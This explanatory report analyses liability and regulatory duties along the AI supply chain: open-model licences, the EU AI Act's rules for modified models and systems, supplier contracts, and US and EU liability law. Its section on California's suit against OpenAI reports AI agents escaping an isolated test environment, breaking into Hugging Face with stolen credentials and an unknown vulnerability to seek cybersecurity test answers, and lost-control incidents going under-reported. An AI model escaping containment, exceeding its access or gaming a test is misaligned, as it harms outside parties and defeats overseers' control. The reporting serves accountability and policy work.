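In November, the delivery company Meituan published LongCat-2.5 under the MIT licence, according to Techkoll's *Meituan släpper öppna vikter till LongCat-2.5, tränad på kinesiska chip* (2026). TechNode's *Ant releases Ling-3.2-air multimodal model under MIT license* (2026) reports that Ant Group chose the same licence for Ling-3.2-air. OraCore's *The Best Open-Source LLMs in 2026* lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro under MIT. The developer guide Build Fast with AI lists DeepSeek V4 under MIT and Google's Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. It adds that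 Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3 and that Alibaba's terms for Qwen3.8 vary between versions. At least five of these seven models have licences with no limits on use.

Google and DeepSeek both attached use restrictions to earlier models, so their newer licences are a move away from such restrictions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models licensed without use restrictions were losing download share to models with use policies. The later releases may have reversed this trend, although people still download older models under the older terms.

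The best overall count comes from Chae and colleagues, who examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 (21.2%) had documentation that referred to a use policy, and 61.4% had permissive licences. Alibaba had a use policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Neither the models' descriptions nor their licences mentioned the policy, so a software firm could read everything that came with a Qwen model without learning that it existed.

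When a software firm builds a hospital triage tool on an MIT-licensed model, the developer passes down no duties about how the model is used. The firm has to set those duties itself, and it cannot tell the hospital that the developer has prohibited dangerous uses.

### The case for permissive release

Permissive licences have advantages. Xinhua's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) argues that open weights let organisations keep private data on their own servers, spare them the cost of training a model from scratch, and give developing countries cheap access to advanced AI. It cites a Singaporean model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, for Southeast Asian languages. Xinhua is Chinese state media promoting Chinese models, but the privacy argument is sound, because a hospital that runs its own model does not have to send patients' messages to an outside host.

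Many programmers also object to use restrictions on principle. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not accept licences that exclude particular fields of use, so a RAIL does not qualify. A practical objection is that a licence will not stop a fraudster who is already willing to break the criminal law, but a broadly worded ban may lead an honest firm to abandon a useful medical product.

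*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) takes a more favourable view of restrictions, noting that they enabled the release of models such as BLOOM while prohibiting uses such as surveillance and disinformation. A restricted release benefits the public if the developer would otherwise keep its model closed. An honest firm can also learn from clear terms about risks it had not considered. But it could learn as much from a short warning and good test results, which do not threaten a lawsuit that the developer is unlikely to bring.

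### Duties for model-sharing platforms

A platform such as Hugging Face is in a better position than the developer to keep terms attached to a model, because many fine-tuners publish their versions there. Chae and colleagues propose that platforms make users acknowledge safety information before downloading, provide a way to report misuse, and remove or restrict models that people repeatedly misuse. They also want platforms to attach information about a model's origins to every version derived from it. They propose all of these as voluntary measures.

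Passing information along with the model may be the most practical of these. Hugging Face already lets uploaders name the model they started from. It could compare the two licences automatically and ask for an explanation when a model under Meta's terms reappears under MIT. It could also show the original's safety results beside the new version's, or state that nobody has retested the new version. This would help the software firm choose a model even if the original licence was MIT and imposed no limits on use.

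Chae and colleagues respond to the objection that such requirements would burden developers and discourage research by arguing that the audience is technically skilled and that weak voluntary measures may invite stricter regulation. The burden would still be heavy for a student who uploads a weekend experiment. A platform could first apply the requirements to its most popular models, which Chae and colleagues found were no better documented than the rest.

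Platforms can't do everything a developer might want. An uploader can leave the origin field blank or upload to another site, and removing a model doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Removing a model because one firm misused it also takes it away from everyone else.

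## The EU AI Act's rules on who is responsible after a change

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives each kind of firm in an AI supply chain its own legal duties. These apply even if no one accepts a licence or copies out a clause. The Act also moves duties from one firm to another when someone changes a model or a product. A change to a product moves duties if it affects the safety requirements or the product's purpose. For a change to a model, the European Commission, the EU's executive, looks mainly at how much computation the change used, and fine-tuning rarely uses enough to count.

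### Models, systems and roles

The Act distinguishes a model, such as a trained language model, from a system, which is a product built around a model. The developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market is that model's "provider". The firm that sells a finished system under its own name is the system's provider, and the organisation that uses the system is its deployer. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the firms in the chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Act has no separate role for fine-tuners, so they have to fit into one of its other roles.

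The Act's main product rules cover only "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as recruitment, critical infrastructure or the triage of emergency patients. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product that existing EU law requires an outside body to assess, such as many medical devices, or because it helps keep such a product safe. In its draft guidelines, the Commission interprets this product test broadly, so the test covers more systems than businesses may have assumed, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

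If the hospital with the triage tool is in France and uses it in its emergency department, the tool is probably high-risk on both grounds. Its provider must manage its risks, document how it works, make sure it is accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it. Before selling the tool, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements.

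### What developers must tell the firms that build on their models

Article 53 gives the developer of a general-purpose model four duties. The developer must keep a technical file, including test results, for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give information and documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission (2025) explains in its July *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* that the developer must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life.

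Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

The duty to inform downstream firms avoids the problem of privity, because the law requires the developer to give the health-software firm documentation even if the two have no contract. A firm in the "squeezed middle" can therefore get some information that it lacked the bargaining power to demand.

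The software firm may not get the developer's test results, however, because Article 53 puts them in the file for the AI Office. Under a voluntary code of practice published by the European Commission (2025), the AI Office can request parts of that file to help national authorities check a high-risk system whose provider did not develop the model. A regulator could therefore see scores that the firm cannot, even though the firm needs them to measure what its fine-tuning changed.

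Developers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the technical file or inform downstream firms, unless the model poses systemic risk. A software firm that builds on a small MIT-licensed model may therefore receive only what the developer chose to publish. A developer does not qualify for the exemption if it limits the model to research or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. The Commission accepts licence terms that place proportionate limits on dangerous uses.

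A developer outside the EU can also avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU market. If the software firm builds the model into a product for the French hospital anyway, the firm becomes the model's provider and has to document training it never saw.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Under the Act, fine-tuning can create a new model, but the Act does not specify when the fine-tuner becomes that model's provider. The European Commission says in its guidelines that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

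If the original model took 5×10^25 operations to train, the threshold is about 1.7×10^25. Suppose that this model has 400 billion parameters, and that the software firm fine-tunes it on 100,000 triage conversations of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each. The training goes through the data four times, which makes 400 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the fine-tuning takes about

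6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^8) ≈ 10^21 operations.

The firm's fine-tuning uses 0.002% of the computation used to train the original model. To reach the one-third threshold, the firm would need about 17,000 times as much computation, or nearly seven trillion tokens of data. Under this rule, it does not become a model provider, however much the model's behaviour changes.

The firm may not know how much computation the developer used. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the guidelines supply a fixed threshold.

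| What the fine-tuner knows about the original model | Threshold in operations |
|---|---|
| Its training took 5×10^25 operations | 1.7×10^25 |
| It poses systemic risk, but the computation is unknown | 3.3×10^24 (a third of 10^25) |
| It is another general-purpose model, and the computation is unknown | 3.3×10^22 (a third of 10^23) |

The triage fine-tune is below all three thresholds. But a firm that does much more training could become a provider only because the original developer did not disclose the model's training compute. For example, if a model without systemic risk took 6×10^24 operations to train, the true threshold is 2×10^24, sixty times the fallback figure. The developer could prevent this problem for its customers by publishing the model's training compute.

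A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the firm must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for its version.

It may be unclear who made the modification when the triage firm fine-tunes through a host's service. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be important, and the firm never holds them.

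The criterion is only indicative, so the European Commission could in principle treat a smaller change as significant, and its guidelines do not bind the courts. But a small firm can reasonably rely on the Commission's *General FAQ*, which says that firms become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original computation.

### Whether computation is the right test

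The main advantage of counting computation is that a firm can do it before training, whereas it can find out how the model's behaviour has changed only afterwards. The rule also spares small firms. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses adapt existing models instead of developing their own, and that a firm making a small modification should not have to take on all of a model provider's duties.

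The guidelines give further reasons. A modification above the threshold will probably have used a lot of new data, which justifies the copyright and data-summary duties. The original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect systemic risk. Training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so a relative threshold treats large and small models alike.

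The argument about data is sound. The argument about foresight is too broad, because the fine-tuning experiments suggest that developers cannot foresee the effects of small changes either. The amount of computation is a reasonable measure of how much there is to document, but not of how much safety has changed.

Lowering the threshold alone would not fix this. Thousands of small firms would have to write copyright policies and data summaries, but Article 53 would still require them only to document their tests, not to ensure that the model meets a safety standard. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently cross the threshold. It describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking" and says it may change its approach as the technology and the market develop.

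Regulators also have to trust the figures that firms report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check them. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that compute thresholds ignore inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. A firm could make a model considerably more capable by giving it more time to work on each answer, without adding to the compute counted toward the threshold.

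An alternative is to measure behaviour directly, by comparing the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to the same questions. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, discusses this approach alongside indirect measures such as computation and the amount of data. The research service says that its series of studies informed the guidelines, so the Commission knew of the alternative when it chose computation.

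A behavioural test would catch a fine-tune that weakened a model's refusals, which the one-third rule does not. But the result depends on the test questions, so the AI Office would have to set them and decide how large a difference counts.

The computing time needed for testing is probably a smaller obstacle. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that a full audit of fine-tuning procedures like those it studied takes minutes to hours of computation, and concludes that auditors' access to the models matters more.

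Regulators could instead look at the kind of change. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that treats system prompts, document retrieval and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. Substantial changes include larger fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards). A firm could apply this rule without running any tests, and it rightly covers attacks on safeguards that take almost no computation. But someone would still have to decide which fine-tuning is minor, and many people would have put the fine-tuning in the safety experiments in that category before seeing the results.

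### When a changed product gets a new provider

Article 25 covers changes to systems. Its current text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, lists three ways another organisation can become the provider of a high-risk system.

| What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | A hospital group offers the triage tool to other clinics under its own brand |
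| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | The hospital's IT department retrains the tool on local records, which the software firm had not planned for |
| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | The hospital sets up a general chatbot to rank emergency patients |

Only the rule on names and trademarks mentions contracts that allocate the duties differently. A hospital that retrains the tool should therefore not expect a contract clause to keep the software firm responsible as provider.

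The original provider is no longer the provider of the changed system, but it must cooperate with the new one. A 2026 amendment specifies that this includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing and validation. This is an improvement because the firm that built a tool usually knows about faults that the next firm would otherwise have to discover.

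The original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company might meet this condition by banning clinical use in its terms. A hospital that ignored the ban would have all of a provider's duties and no right to the company's help in meeting them. This is fair to the company, which never agreed to medical use, but it doesn't help the patients.

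A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The amount of computation does not matter, so a fine-tune of 10^21 operations, far too small for the one-third rule, can still be a substantial modification of the triage tool. If it is, whoever makes it needs a new conformity assessment. Under existing EU guidance on product safety, a firm need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

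If the software firm plans to retrain the tool every three months, it can avoid repeated assessments by describing the retraining and its expected effects in the original one. According to Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define the changes they foresee. A broad definition saves work later, but a regulator should be suspicious of one that covers almost anything. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* argues that the accuracy figure a provider must declare should describe the retraining procedure as a whole, since a test of one version does not describe the next.

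Some changes are hard to fit into these rules. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses several AI systems from different companies. One system scores each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The scoring system's maker releases a planned update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. This is not a substantial modification, and nobody has changed the alarm system. But the alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was tested with, so it may miss patients who are getting worse. Article 25 applies to each system separately, and it is unclear who would have to test the combination.

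Firms may also design their changes to avoid the rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that a deployer might adapt a system through prompts instead of fine-tuning and argue that it had not changed the system enough to become the provider, even if the effect was the same. This argument ought to fail, because the definition of substantial modification does not depend on which technique is used. Schnurr recommends guidance that lists revised prompts, reconfigured filters and weaker human oversight among the changes that may count as substantial, which would make the argument harder to defend.

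### Written agreements with suppliers

A provider often cannot meet the high-risk requirements without help from its suppliers. Article 25(4) requires the provider and any third party that supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. This requirement is the Act's nearest equivalent to a flow-down clause, but the parties write the terms themselves, as they do under HIPAA.

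Companies that publish free and open-source tools are exempt from the requirement to sign an agreement, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A developer that lets anyone download its weights probably could not sign an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk product on them.

It is also unclear which suppliers have to sign. Read literally, Article 25(4) calls for the software firm to make a separate agreement with each supplier, including the developer. Schnurr (2026) argues in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the duty should follow existing contracts instead. The software firm would make an agreement with the host, and the host would get what it needed from the developer.

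The chain approach is more practical, because a firm cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify. But Schnurr acknowledges that the article says little about contracts further up the chain. It does not expressly require the host to obtain matching terms from the developer, whereas HIPAA requires every business associate to obtain the same assurances from its subcontractors. If the Commission adopts the chain approach, it should add a similar requirement, or the software firm may receive only what the host already knows.

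Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms of service, unless they had accepted that use or marketed their product for it. This is meant to protect suppliers such as search engines, which may not know that a medical tool is using them. But large hosts could put the exclusion in their standard terms, and the software firm would then lose its right to help from the suppliers it most depends on. Microsoft, one of those hosts, was among the companies that supported the research programme behind both papers, although Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the conclusions.

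Suppliers have a fair claim to some limits on what they must disclose. Schnurr proposes that they be required to answer only requests tied to a specific legal duty, and that a provider be able to ask for more information about components that affect the system's risks more. For trade secrets, a trusted third party could examine the information and vouch for it. The FDA's proposed master file would do something similar for American device makers.

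The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but it does not appear to have done so as of December 2026. The closest equivalent is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a non-binding working document for public bodies that buy AI. A public hospital could use it in its contract with the software firm. The firm needs model terms more in its contract with its host, where its bargaining position is weakest.

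Firms are also waiting for guidance on Article 25 itself. In June 2026 Schnurr described the AI Office's guidelines on substantial modification and the supply chain as forthcoming, and the Office does not appear to have published a final version since.

### What applies to the triage tool in December 2026

Article 25 does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules, including this article, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028, to those that are high-risk because of product safety law.

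The official reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national regulators. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the planned standards by October 2026. Some delay was justified, because firms would have struggled to prove compliance without the standards. However, most of the duties that matter to the hospital now start later than the developer's.

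The model rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

If the developer's model took 5×10^25 operations to train, the duties in the triage chain are as follows.

| Organisation | Role under the Act | Main duties | In force in December 2026? |
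|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Inform downstream firms; document the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes |
| Host | Supplier to the provider of a high-risk system | Agree in writing what information and access it will give | No |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system, but not of a model | Manage risks; test and document the tool; complete a conformity assessment | No |
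| Hospital | Deployer | Follow the instructions; have competent staff oversee the tool | No |

The tool is probably high-risk on both grounds. Under the amendment, such systems should follow the assessment procedure in product law, but this does not clearly settle which of the two starting dates applies. A cautious firm would prepare for December 2027.

Two regulators will share responsibility for the tool. The AI Office supervises the developer's model, and a national authority will supervise the tool, because the software firm and the developer are separate companies. With some exceptions, the AI Office would supervise both if they belonged to the same corporate group. If patients receive dangerous advice, the two regulators will have to work out together whether the original model or the fine-tuning caused it.

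For now, neither set of rules covers the software firm's fine-tuning. It is too small to make the firm a model provider, and the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. If the tool counts as a medical device, EU medical device law already requires the firm to show that the tool is safe. But the AI Act does not yet require anyone to check how the fine-tuning changed the model. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm will have to test and document the finished tool, whatever the size of the fine-tune. Those requirements will not apply to a fine-tuned chatbot that is not high-risk, or to a small firm that only publishes its fine-tuned model for others to use.

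The amendment also includes a grace period. If the software firm lawfully sells even one copy of the tool before the starting date, it can keep selling that design afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it makes a significant change to the design. This exemption saves firms from redoing products that already work, but a firm that discovers a weakness in its model may hesitate to retrain it if retraining would bring the tool under the full rules.

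## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

A product can injure someone even if every firm behind it has kept its contracts and obeyed the regulators. Suppose the triage tool rates a man's chest pain as not urgent, a nurse approves the rating in two seconds, and the man has a heart attack that leaves him with permanent damage. The firms in the chain will already have contracts that set out how to divide such a loss. The patient is not a party to those contracts, and they usually do not limit whom he can sue.

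### What contracts can settle

Under privity, the patient can't enforce the hospital's contract with the software firm, and the firm can't use that contract against him. If the contract caps the firm's liability, the cap applies to the hospital's claims but not to his. He can sue in tort, bringing claims against the hospital over the nurse's carelessness and against the software firm and developer over a defective or carelessly designed product, even if he has never heard of them.

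American courts answered much of this question in cases about cars. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a wooden wheel collapsed and injured a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. Buick had no contract with the driver and had bought the wheel from another manufacturer. New York's highest court held Buick liable anyway, because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect.

A contract can limit the patient's claim if he accepted it, for example by clicking through terms before typing his symptoms. But courts often refuse to enforce such waivers for essential services. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce an admission form that released a hospital from liability for negligence. A business that loses only money is more likely to be held to the terms it signed. In an injury case, the firms' contracts with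 each other mostly determine who reimburses whom after the patient has won.

### How the loss reaches the firm in the middle

A liability cap limits what a developer owes its customer. Outsiders, such as an injured patient, can still sue the developer for more than the cap, so developers also ask customers for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover whatever those outsiders win from the developer.

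OpenAI's business terms, as published in 2025, capped its liability at the previous twelve months' fees and made customers responsible for claims by outsiders about the customers' own applications. In return, OpenAI indemnified customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, but this would not help a firm whose product had injured a patient.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that developers use indemnity clauses to push liability onto smaller firms that can barely test or fix the underlying model. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, but its claim has some basis, since Meta's Llama licence contains a similar clause.

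Suppose a court awards the patient $5 million and finds the hospital 20% at fault, the software firm 30% and the developer 50%. It holds all three jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the full sum from any of them, and they must then divide the cost among themselves. The software firm has promised to indemnify both the hospital and the developer.

| Situation | Hospital pays | Software firm pays | Developer pays |
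|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnities or caps | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| The firm indemnifies both | Nothing | $5.0 million | Nothing |
| The firm indemnifies both but has only $2 million | $0.86 million | $2.0 million | $2.14 million |
| The law cancels the developer's indemnity and cap | Nothing | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

If the developer had a $300,000 liability cap but no indemnity, the result would depend on whom the patient pursued. If he collected everything from the software firm, the firm could recover $300,000 from the developer and would bear the remaining $4.7 million. If he collected the developer's half from the developer, the developer would pay that half in full despite the cap.

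When the firm has only $2 million, the hospital and developer must cover the other $3 million, which the table assumes they split in proportion to their fault. The hospital's indemnity is then worth less than it appeared, so a careful hospital would also ask for proof of insurance. The patient still receives his $5 million under joint and several liability, but many US states have restricted that rule. Where each defendant owes only its own share, he would collect $3.5 million from the hospital and developer and might never receive the other $1.5 million.

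### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Two American cases test whether an injured person can sue a firm further up the supply chain. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot app her 14-year-old son had used heavily before he died by suicide. She also sued Google, alleging that the app's founders first built the underlying technology while working there and that Google supplied the computing services that ran it.

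In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of the claims to proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the decision as an example of courts beginning to treat AI systems as products. Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in its design, not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

Garcia sought to hold Google liable on two grounds. The first was that Google had supplied a component of the app. A component supplier can be liable if the component is itself defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a product and the combination was defective. Garcia alleged that Google had helped to integrate its models into the app, and Conway found this plausible enough to let the claim proceed. The second ground was that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a dangerous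 product, partly by providing the computing power. Google replied that the two companies were separate and that it had neither designed nor managed the app.

In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and several brought by other families, on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Google was liable. The 2025 ruling does not bind other courts, but it still gives lawyers a reason to name the supplier as a defendant. That October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026). Anyone with a new claim against it would therefore have good reason to pursue a solvent supplier.

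A host that sells the same access to thousands of customers would probably not count as taking a substantial part in the triage tool's design, but a developer whose engineers helped choose the fine-tuning data might. This could discourage developers from helping their customers at all, which would be bad because the software firm needs the developer's test questions and advice. Courts could reduce the problem by distinguishing help with testing a product from help with designing it.

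### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not his prospective employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

US employment discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent of employers that used its hiring software. Mobley's complaint alleged that employers had delegated part of the traditional work of hiring to the software, which recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin distinguished this from using a spreadsheet or an email program, to which employers delegate no such decisions. She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

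In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. A single employer would face claims only from its own applicants, while a vendor that thousands of employers use could face claims from all of their applicants together. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated.

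*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case alongside *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline was not excused because it used a vendor's software, and under Lin's reasoning a vendor may still be liable for software it has sold to someone else.

Lin was interpreting employment statutes, so her ruling would not automatically make the triage firm the hospital's agent in a negligence claim. But her reasoning suggests that a vendor takes on more risk as its customer hands it more of the decision. If the hospital's nurses really review each rating, the software firm has a better argument that it sold only a tool.

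### California's case against OpenAI

*People v. OpenAI Foundation* concerns harm to an outsider before a model had reached any customer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. They accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

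California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

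Bonta's two legal claims are that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its testing was a public nuisance because it endangered the public. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any contract. According to the complaint, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation.

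OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since July. In early December, the case was less than three weeks old, and the court had not ruled on whether any of the allegations were true.

The state wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total for both would be $400,000, but courts can count violations differently and reach much larger sums. The state also wants court-ordered changes and the profits from the alleged violations, which could matter more to OpenAI. None of these remedies would directly compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

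OpenAI trained, ran and tested the agents itself, so it has no fine-tuner or deployer to blame. If the case reaches judgment, it could help establish how much care a developer owes to people outside its contracts. Other states are already suing over released products. Boone counts at least eight with cases against OpenAI over its chatbot, including allegations of dangerous medical advice. Florida's ten-count complaint pleads strict liability and negligence under existing law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

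### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date and expressly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

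If the French hospital's tool injures a patient, the directive would apply to the organisations as follows.

| Organisation | When it is liable | Its main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm, as the product's manufacturer | The tool is defective | The defect arose later and outside its control |
| Developer, as a component maker | Its model is defective and makes the tool defective | The defect came from the tool's design or the software firm's instructions |
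| Hospital | It substantially modifies the tool outside the software firm's control and puts it into service | The defect is in a part it did not change |

A modification can be substantial if product safety law treats it as such. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. The amount of computation used to make the change is irrelevant, although it matters under the AI Act's rule for modified models.

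The developer will often blame the fine-tuning. The safety experiments make this defence plausible, but they also show how hard it may be to tell which firm's training caused a particular answer. Under the directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient has shown that it is likely. If both firms are liable, the patient can recover full compensation from either.

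Blycha and colleagues note that a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by software updates it controls, or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety.

The directive bars firms from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person, but it doesn't generally cancel indemnities between businesses. The developer would have to pay the patient and could still try to recover the money from the software firm under their contract. The software firm could therefore end up with the same $5 million bill as in the American example.

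The one concession to small suppliers is that a manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from a micro or small company that made a defective software component. This may help a start-up sell a specialised filter to a large medical software company, but it does not help when the start-up is the manufacturer and its supplier is a large AI developer.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the software firm builds such a model into a product it sells, the firm is still liable for the product, and may have nobody upstream to share the compensation. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not discrimination alone, so a European version of Mobley's claim would need another law.

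The directive will apply to new products almost a year before the first of the AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems takes effect. A French patient may therefore be able to sue over a defective new tool before the AI Act requires anyone to test it.

### Liability proposals in the United States

American proposals differ in how much a victim would have to prove and which firms would pay. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could be liable for unauthorised changes or misuse, but could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent. A hospital, for example, could avoid paying for the developer's fault, but a patient could still seek compensation from the hospital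 if the developer were bankrupt.

Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objects that the bill's factual findings appear to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided liability. That is a good reason to write the findings carefully, but Congress does not have to wait for a verdict before creating a remedy.

In 2026 lawmakers and advocates added several more proposals. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on AI hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). The Future of Life Institute wrote two model bills for states to adopt, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) and the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), known as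 the ARCH Act.

| Proposal | Who could pay | What the victim would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that misuse or change a system without permission | Carelessness, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers | Failure to take care against foreseeable harm |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill, as Hawley outlined it | AI companies and users | Reckless design by the company or reckless deployment by the user |
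| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers | A defect that caused the harm |
| ARCH Act | Developers of the most powerful models | That the model caused catastrophic harm |

Hawley's bill would also make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to AI companies and users. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that criminal law has a role but often requires proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He recommended strict liability for developers (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

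A week later Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Another Senate draft combines a duty of care for AI firms with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, that override could affect states that wanted to adopt the institute's model bills.

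An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit developers' liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The ARCH Act does almost the reverse, using similar thresholds to decide when developers must pay without proof of fault. Published reports can help regulators, but they are a poor substitute for compensation, and a developer can publish an accurate report about a model that later causes a disaster.

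### How strict liability would work

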